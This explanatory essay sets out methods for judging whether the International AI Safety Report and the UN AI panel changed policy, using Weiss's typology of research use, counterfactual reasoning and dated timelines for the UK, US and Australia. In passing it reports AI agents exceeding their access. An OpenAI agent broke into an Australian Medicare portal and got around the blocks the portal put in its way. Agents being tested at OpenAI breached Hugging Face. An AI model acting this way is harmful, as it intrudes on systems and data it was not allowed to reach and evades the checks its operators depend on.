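# How to tell whether scientific assessments of AI risk changed policy

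## What a scientific assessment of AI risk is, and what it means to say it changed policy

Since 2023 governments have asked groups of scientists to review the evidence on the risks of artificial intelligence, hoping the results will guide laws, budgets and international agreements. The best known review is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ("the Report"), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In October 2025 its website described it as "already shaping debates and informing evidence-based decisions" among researchers and policymakers. A claim like this must be specific enough to be proved wrong before anyone can usefully test it by comparing dates, counting citations, interviewing officials and working out what would probably have happened anyway.

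The website's sentence is true only if at least one official with a say in some decision read the Report's findings, or was briefed on them, while the decision was still open. The findings must then have changed something, such as the wording of a bill or the size of a budget, and the change must be one that would not have happened without the Report. Nobody can check this, because the sentence names no decision or official. The word "informing" is also especially easy to satisfy, since a minister who reads a summary and then does exactly what she had planned has, in ordinary English, made an informed decision.

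### The Report and the UN panel

A scientific assessment is an organised effort to collect and judge existing knowledge, without running new experiments, and publish it in a form meant to help decisions. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science for governments. In January 2025 the UK government named it as the inspiration for the Report, and predicted that the Report would become "the global handbook on AI safety". *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) justifies the analogy on the grounds that experience with climate change suggests a shared, science-based understanding of the problem is an important first step towards countries acting together. If this is right, most of the influence will be slow and several steps removed from any one decision, which will make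 it hard to detect.

On 1 November 2023 the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, issued a declaration committing them to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. A day later the UK, as host, announced that it had commissioned Bengio to chair the review that became the Report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the review to summarising the best existing research and identifying priorities for more, with no policy or regulatory recommendations.

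The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules for the first edition, gives the Chair, Bengio, the choice of writers and the final decision on scope and wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to the summit may nominate one member, as may the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Panel members comment on drafts but have no veto; a member who still disagrees with the near-final text can have the dissent printed in a footnote or appendix. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a writing team of more than 30 people, with a secretariat drawn from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

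Many of the advisers hold government posts. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 includes France's national coordinator for AI, an adviser in the European AI Office and the chief scientific adviser of the British department responsible for technology. According to the same notice, members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. This is a sensible way to get a long document read, but it makes the Report's effect on policy harder to establish, because a person who comments on the Report one month and works on national policy the next can bring ideas from the Report into policy or from policy into the Report.

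The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is set up differently. The General Assembly founded it in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, on civilian uses of AI only. The panel's 40 members produce the assessments themselves. They may consult outside experts informally, but no second panel of government nominees advises them. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the Secretary-General picked the 40 from more than 2,600 applicants, with "due consideration" to names that governments put forward, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings.

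Some of the same people are involved in both bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was also the UN's nominee on the Report's advisory panel. So an official who repeats one of Bengio's warnings in late 2026 could have got it from either body, or from Bengio's speeches and interviews. Anyone who claims influence has to specify which of the now seven candidate publications they mean.

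| Date | Publication | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | The Report |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | The Report |
| October 2025 | First key update | The Report |
| November 2025 | Second key update | The Report |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition | The Report |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report | UN panel |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief, on a security breach by AI agents | UN panel |

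The key updates are short supplements. The writers explained in an opinion piece, mentioned in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that they added them because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI timed its first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN conference where the panel presents its work. The *Preliminary Report* came out five days before governments gathered in Geneva, and it covers seven domains, from health and education to child safety. The Report's second edition is much narrower. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as copyright and environmental impact, partly to complement the UN panel.

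### Why nobody can match a law to a recommendation

When an expert commission recommends a licensing scheme and parliament passes one, an evaluator can at least compare the recommendation with the law. The Report contains no recommendations, so an evaluator can't make that comparison.

The Report does describe practices that a law might require, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. But a law's resemblance to the Report is weak evidence of influence, because the Report synthesises published research and existing practice. A legislator could have taken the same point from the original study, or from a company already following the practice. The Report notes that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 (documents that set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve), and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some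 of these practices into legal requirements. A later law that requires such a framework would therefore resemble the Report even if the Report had no influence on it. An evaluator should look for traces of what can be distinctive about the Report, namely its selection of evidence, its judgement of how strong that evidence is, and the standing that so many nominated advisers lend it.

The Report can support opposing policies. Its stated aim is to help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. One official could use the Report's account of growing risks to speed up a bill, and another could use its account of missing evidence to delay one.

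Before the February 2026 summit in India, where the second edition of the Report was to be presented, its Chair, Bengio, told Transformer that he did not expect the meeting to produce treaties. He spoke of informal coordination between countries instead. An evaluator who looked only for treaties would therefore be judging the Report by a standard that Bengio never set.

### What counts as a change in policy

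Laws are the easiest policies to find, but a search limited to them will miss a good deal. Governments also set up institutions, move money between budgets, sign declarations, drop plans and reverse earlier positions. Some of these actions leave little written evidence. A ministry that quietly abandons a draft bill after a briefing seldom publishes its reasons, and a budget line can grow without any document mentioning AI risk. An assessment can also have an effect without any visible change, for example by helping to save a testing programme that a finance ministry wanted to cut.

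A policy reversal counts as a change even when it goes against what the scientists would have liked. The United States had a Commerce Department lawyer on the Report's advisory panel in July 2025, but is not among the countries named in the second edition. Seventeen days after that edition appeared, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios presented this as a position the administration had already stated many times, so the Report is unlikely to have provoked it, despite the timing. When a government does what the scientists hoped, the claim that the Report caused it should get the same scrutiny.

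If enough kinds of change count as influence, at least one will always have followed a report's release, whether or not the report caused it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by naming in advance the decision and the kind of influence they are looking for. A finding might have settled a choice, changed how officials understood the problem, or helped them defend a position they already held.

### The causal vocabulary

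*Attribution* is the claim that a policy, or some feature of it, would have been different without the assessment. For example, someone might claim that the General Assembly would never have founded its AI panel in 2025 if the Report had not shown that such a review was feasible.

*Contribution* is the weaker claim that the assessment was one of several causes that together produced the policy. In the same example, the Report would be one cause of the UN panel, alongside the advisory body that proposed such a panel in 2024 and the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which UN members accepted the idea that September. This claim has some support, because the UK promised in its November 2023 announcement that the Report's analysis would inform that advisory body. But the UK made the promise before any of the Report was written, so it shows how the Report could have influenced the advisory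 body but not whether it did.

Both claims depend on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the assessment had not existed or had not reached the decision-makers. For the UN panel, the counterfactual is that the advisory body still meets in 2023 and 2024, has no Report to read, and may well propose a scientific panel anyway. Evaluators can't observe this, so they have to infer it from evidence such as what the advisers had said they wanted before the interim report appeared.

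A *confounder* is a third factor that produces both the attention to an assessment and the policy, making it seem that one caused the other. On 21 September 2026, the UN panel published its brief on the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents being tested at OpenAI. The same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Alarm at the breach could have prompted both, but dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* credits the leaders of Finland and Norway with the declaration and does not identify what prompted it. There were other possible confounders during the same General Assembly. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council, as the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* recounts, and Australia's prime minister announced at the Assembly that an OpenAI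 agent had broken into a government agency.

*Reverse causation* means that the policy influenced the assessment, rather than the other way around. The UK government (2023) launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit that gave rise to the Report, and the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now helps to run the Report's secretariat. Because the institute and the Report cite each other, a careless reader could easily conclude that the Report led to the institute's creation. The Report's subject matter also followed policy. Bengio and colleagues justify the second edition's focus on frontier risks by quoting the Bletchley Declaration, so where the two documents share concerns, the politicians wrote them down first.

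### Who needs the answer, and what mistakes cost

Funders have the most urgent need to know whether the assessments changed policy. The UN panel relies on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it during a review in 2027. By then the panel will have published little more than two annual reports and some briefs. Governments also have to decide whether nominating advisers and releasing officials' time is worthwhile. The authors need to know which features of their work reach anyone, because they keep changing them. For the second edition, they added forecasts and scenarios and narrowed the scope to make it more useful. Critics who think the assessments exaggerate the risks, or give governments an excuse for delay, are also making a claim about influence and need the same evidence for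 it.

When people give an assessment too much credit for a policy, they put money and expert time (more than 100 experts contributed to each full edition) into further reports and fail to study the policy's real cause, which may be a security breach or a national institute's test results. This can also damage the assessment itself. Both bodies promise not to prescribe policy, so if their supporters claim particular laws as achievements, opponents of those laws have a reason to treat the scientists as lobbyists.

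Giving an assessment too little credit can instead end useful work. A funder who sees no law that names the Report might close a project that was changing how officials in 30 countries understood the problem. Rebuilding it would be slow. The UN agreed on a panel in September 2024 and took about 17 months to appoint its members. Authors who wrongly believe that nobody listens may start making recommendations to get noticed, and lose the governments that agreed to take part because there were none.

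## Deciding what kind of influence to look for

To test whether the Report influenced policy, researchers need to specify who used it, for which decision, how and between which dates. A hypothetical claim is that, between February and June 2026, the officials drafting a country's AI strategy read the Report's second edition and, because of its findings on testing, turned a promise to encourage tests of new models into a duty to carry them out. This claim would be false if the drafters never read the Report, if the duty was already in their January draft, or if they added it because a coalition partner insisted.

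A claim that research influenced policy usually needs to identify who was influenced more precisely than "the government". According to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), hardly any official can put research into effect alone, because most decisions also depend on building coalitions and accommodating other people's values. A claim that research influenced the drafting team therefore also needs to show how the team's wording survived the finance ministry and the cabinet.

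The claim must also specify the kind of use. Otherwise, someone who looks for a draft amended in response to the Report and finds none could claim instead that the Report shaped officials' thinking.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The usual classification of research use as instrumental, conceptual or symbolic dates from the 1970s, when researchers began asking whether governments used the social science they were paying for. In a 1977 article, the American scholar Carol Weiss argued that officials turn to research mainly to understand a problem, and less often to find a solution. Carrie Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than direct use, and much harder to observe. Knorr's *Policymakers' use of social science knowledge*, also from 1977, drew a different contrast in its subtitle, "symbolic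 or instrumental?" *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) lists a 1978 work by Pelz among those that added conceptual and symbolic uses to a field that had mostly measured instrumental ones.

*Instrumental use* means that officials apply a finding directly to a particular decision. *Conceptual use* means that a finding changes how officials understand a problem without settling a particular decision. *Symbolic use* means that officials cite a finding to justify a position they reached on other grounds.

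Definitions of research use differ, and the choice of definition can change whether an assessment counts as influential. Landry and colleagues count use as instrumental only if a study leads its users to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The National Research Council requires only that officials apply research directly to a decision, so an official who consulted the Report on a testing rule and then left the rule unchanged could qualify. The stricter definition is the right one for claims about influence. But Landry and colleagues define conceptual use too strictly. They limit it to new interpretations that change no decisions, which excludes cases where officials come to see a problem differently and eventually change their decisions as a result, as an assessment's supporters hope they will.

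Some researchers add *imposed use*, where a rule requires officials to consult research. Such a rule is poor evidence that officials follow it. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2021) surveyed 224 American state officials for *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*. The 43% who worked in states that required research evidence in mental health policy reported imposed use no more often than the rest.

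Landry and colleagues preferred a ladder with six rungs: researchers transmit their results, and practitioners read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a choice, and apply them. Each rung assumes that the one below has been reached. This is a problem for anyone studying citations, because an official can cite a long report without having read it. *Knowledge in process*, a study of Dutch local health policy, finds no obvious place on the ladder for symbolic use.

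### Weiss's seven meanings

In 1979 Weiss distinguished seven meanings of "using research". The descriptions below follow AcaWiki's summary of the article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. The last column matches each meaning to the nearest of the three kinds of use.

| Weiss's model | How research and policy are connected | Nearest kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | A discovery opens up a possibility, and development and application follow | Instrumental |
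| Problem-solving | Officials who agree on a goal find or commission the information they lack | Instrumental |
| Interactive | Researchers, officials, journalists and interest groups make sense of a problem together | Instrumental or conceptual |
| Political | People who have already taken sides use research as ammunition | Symbolic |
| Tactical | An agency uses the existence of research to deflect criticism or gain prestige | Symbolic |
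| Enlightenment | Ideas spread slowly among officials and the informed public | Conceptual |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow the concerns of the time | Conceptual, at most |

The match is loosest in the last row. If scientists and ministers both began paying attention to frontier AI because the same products alarmed them, that alarm is a confounder, and the research may have had no effect.

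Most people who say that a report shaped policy probably have the problem-solving model in mind. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" because it requires so many conditions to hold at once. Identifiable people must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The research must give them that information while they are still deciding, in terms that fit their choice. The findings must be clear-cut and must not conflict with strong political interests.

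The Report meets few of these conditions, partly by design. It comes out when an edition is ready or a summit is due, regardless of where any country's bill stands. It also explains at length where the evidence is thin. Weiss did find occasional direct effects, usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". Instrumental use of the Report might therefore be easier to find in a national AI institute's test procedures than in statutes.

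### Two reasons to cite an expert

Symbolic use covers at least two activities. Boswell (2009) argues in *The symbolic functions of knowledge* that organisations use expert knowledge either to make themselves look legitimate or to lend credibility to policies they favour. She calls both uses symbolic because the organisation values the knowledge as a signal of authority, whatever its content.

A new AI agency can gain credibility with ministries by helping to run the Report or seconding staff to it, even if nobody at the agency reads the chapter on biological weapons. A minister defending a testing law against complaints about cost needs a specific finding, such as evidence that the tests catch real dangers. An evaluator can tell these two uses of the Report apart by checking whether a citation of it depends on any particular finding.

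Neither use has to be cynical, and Boswell rejects the theory that officials draw on expertise as part of a calculated strategy to expand their power. An evaluator can therefore show symbolic use without proving that anyone meant to deceive, but does need evidence that the position came before the finding.

Officials can also use research without producing any policy. In *Looking for interaction*, de Goede, van Bon-Martens and colleagues (2012) count it as symbolic use when officials cite ongoing research as a reason for doing nothing elsewhere. A government would be using the Report this way if it answered every call for an AI law by promising to wait for the next edition.

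### How often officials report each use

Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) made the first large attempt to count the three uses, surveying 833 Canadian government officials for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*. According to Purtle and colleagues, the officials worked in provincial agencies and answered in 1998, with a response rate of 35%. All three uses played a significant part in the agencies' work at the same time. Conceptual use was the most common, followed by symbolic and then instrumental use, according to the summary of earlier evidence in Zardo and Collie's *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* (2015).

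Amara and colleagues found that a few factors predicted how much officials used research, though differently for each kind of use. Purtle and colleagues mention two that were associated with all three kinds: the resources an agency devoted to using research, and officials' contact with researchers. The Report's advisory panel provides such contact. Heavy use of the Report in panel members' ministries would therefore be unsurprising, and would not show whether the Report had changed anything there. Similarly, de Goede and colleagues found that among 155 Dutch local health officials, involvement in the research was associated with more instrumental use and more symbolic use.

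The Canadian figures are a rough guide at best. Amara and colleagues asked only one question about each kind of use, and officials may not notice, or admit, that they cite research to defend a position they have already taken. The survey covered university research in general, and the answers differed greatly between policy domains.

Later surveys differ on which use of research is most common. Zardo and Collie surveyed 372 staff at two injury-compensation agencies in the Australian state of Victoria, of whom 145 had used academic research in the past year. Half of those 145 said their main purpose was conceptual, 30% said instrumental and 19% said symbolic. In the American survey by Purtle and colleagues, the three uses were about equally common. Purtle and colleagues also describe a study in Sydney, in which Williamson and colleagues asked health officials how they had developed 131 specific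 policy documents. The most common use there was tactical, meaning that officials used research to persuade others or support a position.

The Sydney result is the most relevant to the Report because an evaluator of AI policy also starts from particular documents. Officials may remember what they learned from research when they think about their work in general, but may remember having to defend a document when they think about that one alone. So when a strategy cites the Report, symbolic use is a likely explanation from the start.

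### Looking beyond policies

William Clark and colleagues spent several years comparing environmental assessments, in cases ranging from climate negotiations to farmers' planting decisions in Zimbabwe. They first defined influence as an assessment's ability to make governments and others adopt different policies and behaviour. In their 2006 book, they explain that they dropped this definition because earlier research had shown that looking only at policies would miss much of what assessments do, since the effects can be indirect and take a long time to appear.

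Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, therefore looked for changes across the whole "issue domain", the arena in which people with different beliefs and preferences try to deal with a shared problem. The domain includes the participants and their goals, interests, beliefs, strategies and resources. It also includes the institutions that constrain them, the way they frame the problem, the agenda, and existing policies and behaviour.

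If a finance ministry starts sending someone to meetings on AI safety, AI policy has a new participant. If officials start calling their difficulty an "evidence dilemma", as the Report does, they have adopted a framing. Neither change is a policy, but either could affect later policies. All these elements also change for other reasons, so Clark and colleagues asked their case-study authors to separate the changes that assessments caused from the rest. Because there are so many elements to search, an evaluator of the Report should pick one or two in advance.

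Halfway through the project, Clark and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong, in almost every case, to concentrate on the published report. Much of the influence came from the social process around it, in which scientists, officials and others argued, analysed data and learned from one another before and after publication. The Report's advisers see drafts, so a ministry could change its plans months before an edition appears. An evaluator who counted only what happened after publication would wrongly dismiss that case.

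Clark and colleagues also concluded that an assessment has influence only if potential users see it as *salient* (relevant to their decisions), *credible* (scientifically sound) and *legitimate* (produced by a fair process that took account of their concerns). Two readers of the same document can disagree about these qualities. For example, a ministry whose nominee commented on the drafts may find the Report legitimate when a ministry without one does not. The evaluator can therefore check early on what the official who supposedly changed course thought of the Report. If she thought it irrelevant or unfair, instrumental and conceptual use both become hard to believe, but symbolic use is still plausible because she could cite the Report to people who respect it.

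### What each kind of use should leave behind

The table splits symbolic use along Boswell's lines. The times are rough estimates.

| Kind of use | Trace it should leave | What would count against it | Time to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | A draft changes after officials receive a finding, and a memo or minute connects the two | The final wording was already in drafts from before the finding reached them | Weeks to about two years, while the decision is open |
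| Conceptual | Officials adopt new categories or questions, even in documents that do not cite the assessment | They used the same categories earlier, or officials who had no contact with the assessment adopted them at the same time | Often several years |
| Symbolic, to support a policy | Officials add a citation late, beside a position already on record | They were undecided or opposed before they read the finding | Days to months, whenever the policy needs defending |
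| Symbolic, to lend an organisation authority | Forewords, launches and job descriptions mention the assessment but few of its findings | Staff apply particular findings in their routine work | As soon as the organisation can announce its involvement |

Suppose a national AI strategy published in June 2026 contains this sentence: "In line with the International AI Safety Report, developers will test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities before release." By itself, this shows only that someone involved in the drafting knew of the Report. A drafter could have copied the sentence from another country's strategy.

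It would be evidence of instrumental use if the January draft only encouraged testing, an adviser then sent the team a summary of the Report's evidence on tests, and the next draft made tests compulsory, with a covering note citing the summary as the reason. The evaluator would still have to check that nothing else in between, such as an accident or a change of minister, had prompted the revision.

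The evidence for conceptual use would come from older documents. Perhaps the ministry's 2023 strategy treated AI risk as a matter of privacy and bias, but in 2025 its officials attended briefings on the first edition and began to sort risks as the Report does, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. When they wrote the new strategy, including a duty to test seemed obvious to them, though no single finding had persuaded them to do so.

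The use would instead be symbolic, in support of a policy, if the governing party had promised compulsory tests in its 2024 manifesto and the press office had added the words about the Report a week before publication because developers were complaining about the cost. It would be symbolic in Boswell's other sense if the sentence appeared in a passage on the international standing of the ministry's new AI unit, next to the name of the country's nominee to the advisory panel, and no rule or budget for testing followed.

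More than one of these accounts can be true, because different people may have used the Report differently. A symbolic citation can also affect its audience. The National Research Council points out that opponents find it harder to ignore an argument when it rests on evidence. If citing the Report persuaded a reluctant coalition partner to accept compulsory tests, the Report helped produce the policy, even though it taught the minister nothing. The evaluator should then rewrite the claim to name the coalition partner as the person influenced, and test the new version.

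### Whether conceptual use can be refuted

A critic could still object that claims of conceptual use are too vague to disprove. Many officials have changed their minds about AI since 2023, and a supporter of the Report can credit it with almost any of those changes. If officials have not changed their minds, the supporter can say the influence needs more time.

The research gives this objection some support. Landry and colleagues repeat Robert Rich's complaint that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories. The review *What are health professionals' intentions toward using research and products of research* describes a study in which nurses could easily give examples of instrumental use but couldn't tell conceptual from symbolic use. The National Research Council doubts that people who use research can sharply distinguish the ways they use it, and notes that nobody else has access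 to their thinking.

One response is to ask more precise questions. De Goede and colleagues split conceptual use into three questions: whether a report had improved officials' understanding of health problems in their region, whether it had improved their understanding of those in their own municipality, and whether it had given them new long-term ideas. Research Impact, a Canadian website, describes a questionnaire for nursing home care workers with the item "Help change your mind?" People can answer no to questions like these, so conceptual use is at least measurable. But the answers are self-reports, and people may be wrong about what changed their minds.

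A better response is to make the claim more specific. An evaluator might predict that officials who attended briefings on the second edition will go from treating missing evidence as a reason to wait, as they did in 2025, to treating it as a reason to write rules that are easy to revise by the end of 2026. The claim fails if the officials' 2025 papers already argued for revisable rules, or if the officials are still arguing for delay at the end of 2026. The case that the briefings caused the switch is much weaker if ministries that had no briefings made the same switch at the same time.

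This answers the objection only where the evaluator can name the people and the date. Weiss's enlightenment model also covers ideas that spread through the press and public debate until nobody remembers where they came from. Such influence may well be real, but no study of a single decision could refute it, so an evaluator should not list it among the Report's demonstrated effects. Weiss also warned that simplified and mistaken ideas spread the same way, and that the result could be "endarkenment". An official who changed her mind because of the Report may have misunderstood it.

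## Checking dates: AI policy before and after the international reports

The easiest way to test a claim that an assessment influenced a policy is to check whether the policy came first. An evaluator puts the histories of the policy and the assessment on one timeline, often using only public documents. If the policy is older than every draft of the assessment, the claim fails. The test can't confirm influence, because every policy also comes after many events that had nothing to do with it.

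### Finding the right dates

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing which dates to compare. Governments announce policies long after they start work on them, and some officials see the Report in draft. The evaluator should therefore take four steps:

1. Write down the particular feature of the policy that the assessment might have changed, such as a duty to test models or a new regulator. Governments often announce several features on the same day that have very different histories.
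2. Find the earliest sign of that feature, both in public and inside government. Public signs include manifestos, speeches and consultation papers. Internal signs, such as drafts, minutes and budget bids, usually require a freedom-of-information request or a helpful official.
3. Find out when the assessment's findings first reached the officials who worked on the policy. If a colleague sat on the Report's advisory panel, this could be the day that colleague passed on a draft. Otherwise it is the publication date or later.
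4. List the other events that could have moved the same officials, such as elections, summits, foreign laws and accidents, with the date on which the officials learned of each.

If the earliest sign of the feature predates the assessment's first draft, the assessment did not create the feature. It may still have helped in a narrower way, for example by keeping the policy from being dropped. If the earliest sign falls between the first draft and publication, the evaluator needs to find out who had the draft. If it falls after publication, the assessment may have influenced the policy, but the evaluator needs other evidence to tell whether it did.

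### The UK and the United States, 2023 to 2025

| Date | Policy | The Report |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK announces a taskforce on advanced AI | |
| 26 October 2023 | UK prime minister promises an AI Safety Institute | UK prime minister proposes an international scientific report |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | |
| 2 November 2023 | UK turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute | UK announces that it has commissioned Bengio |
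| December 2023 | Donald Trump, then a candidate, promises to cancel Biden's order | |
| 17 May 2024 | | Interim report |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | |
| 29 January 2025 | | First full edition |
| 14 February 2025 | UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute | |
| June 2025 | US renames its own AI Safety Institute | |

The Report did not cause the UK to set up its AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the Institute as an evolution of the taskforce, whose researchers became the Institute's first staff. Ministers announced the taskforce, with an initial £100 million, in April 2023, about seven months before the decision to commission the Report and 13 months before the interim report.

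The government's stated reasons also did not come from the Report. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The paper argues that companies were testing their own models without a common standard, and that only governments could run tests involving national security. For the risks themselves, it refers to a review the government had published in October 2023. Scientific evidence may well have influenced the decision, but it came from sources other than the Report.

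Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, proposed the Institute and the international report in the same speech. The government expected the Institute to influence the report, since it planned for the Institute's research to inform Bengio's writers.

The Report could, however, have influenced later British funding decisions. The 2023 paper promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the Institute could show that it still needed the money. Officials reviewing that condition in 2025 or 2026 could have used the Report. An evaluator looking for the Report's influence in Britain would do better to study those funding reviews than the Institute's creation.

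Biden's order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, also came too early. He signed it three days before the UK announced that it had commissioned Bengio.

The Report can be ruled out as a cause of the revocation because Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order, more than five months before the interim report. The date of the revocation is not enough to show this, because although Trump revoked the order nine days before the first full edition, the interim report had been public for eight months by then. The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. An evaluator who began with the platform would have wrongly dated the policy to after the interim report.

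The renaming of the UK institute is the hardest of these cases, because it came 16 days after the first full edition. Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, crime and the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons. The Report covers these risks, so a supporter could argue that its evidence encouraged the narrower focus.

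The Report's other contents make this unlikely. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa) describes how the Institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and dropped references to unequal outcomes. In 2023 the government had made societal impacts, including bias and discrimination, one of the Institute's four priorities for testing. The first full edition of the Report also treats bias as a risk, so the Institute was moving away from a subject that the Report had just reviewed.

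Rachovitsa suggests instead that the UK was aligning itself with the new American administration. Both governments had refused to sign the declaration at that month's AI summit in Paris, and the United States renamed its own institute in June. This explanation fits the dates at least as well, but it is also an inference. The Report's publication date doesn't help decide between the two, because the Institute housed the Report's secretariat and its staff could have seen drafts long before January. Internal papers showing when and why Kyle's department first discussed a new name would be much better evidence.

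### Australia and the Medicare breach

In 2026 accidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, became a serious rival to the international reports as an explanation for new policy. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It reached some non-public files but apparently no patient records. On 10 November ministers announced that they would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and set up a regulator to enforce them.

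Officials gave the breach as their reason. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review, released on 24 September, start from OpenAI's report of the incident and mention neither the Report nor the UN panel. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said of the breach that "it can't be allowed to happen again" when he announced the new duties in November (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

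To test this explanation, an evaluator has to use the date on which the government learned of the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government only on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox that officials checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). So the breach can't explain anything the government did in the twelve weeks between 18 June and 10 September, and it did a good deal:

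- On 10 July Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), on the website of an independent MP, reported that the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, wanted action on frontier risks as well as everyday harms.
- On 15 July Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, announced mandatory national standards for AI and an Office of AI in his own department to design them. He aimed to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027.
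- On 20 July the government published its priorities for protecting consumers from AI, and on 20 August a joint parliamentary committee on AI came into being, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

The policy was therefore under way before officials knew about the breach. Reuters also reported that the government had been toughening its language earlier, in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Charlton said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language article relaying the Australian broadcaster ABC.

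But the November plan is about the safety of frontier models, and the policy that Albanese announced in July was mostly about other issues. His speech dealt at length with copyright and data centres' use of power and water, and he said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk. The table dates each main part of the November plan separately, using its earliest public sign. Internal documents could show that some parts began earlier.

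| Part of the November 2026 plan | Earliest public sign | What the breach could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rules for AI | January 2024, when the government promised to consider them | Why the rules now concentrate on frontier companies |
| Independent checks of models | November 2025, when ministers said a new institute would test models | Why companies must now allow the checks |
| Rapid reporting of incidents | By 24 September 2026, in the terms of reference | Most of it, given how slowly OpenAI reported |
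| A dedicated regulator | 10 November 2026 | Probably the change of plan since July |
| Published safety and security frameworks | 10 November 2026, as a legal duty | Very little |

The proposed regulator is the best evidence that the breach changed policy. In July, Charlton had said that every relevant agency would pursue AI safety, using existing laws and some new powers, and that no single agency would be in charge. By November, the government wanted a specialised regulator. The breach is the most obvious event in between, but there were others. In October, for example, officials took several government websites offline after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

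Ministers' statements about the breach also need checking. The Straits Times reported that the government "seized on the breach" to strengthen its case for joining the September declaration on human control of AI (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026). Officials can use an accident symbolically, just as they can a report, so a minister's claim that a breach made new rules necessary does not prove that the Report had no influence.

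### What the assessments could have added

The breach gave the government an obvious reason to demand quicker warnings, but much less reason to make companies publish safety and security frameworks or manage serious risks from their models in general. The last two are among the six duties listed in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Duties like these are a sensible place to look for any influence of either international assessment on the plan.

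The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as Australia's representative on the advisory panel for the Report's second edition. Zhu could have discussed the Report's material on safety frameworks with officials before or after February 2026. However, the Office of AI is in the prime minister's department. An evaluator would need to show that the people designing the standards there got the findings from Zhu or from the published Report.

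Those people could also have found the idea elsewhere. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) already referred to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading companies had agreed to identify and manage the risks of their models. By November 2026, officials could also copy California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Given these dates, we can claim at most that the Report contributed to this duty, perhaps by persuading officials that frameworks are useful.

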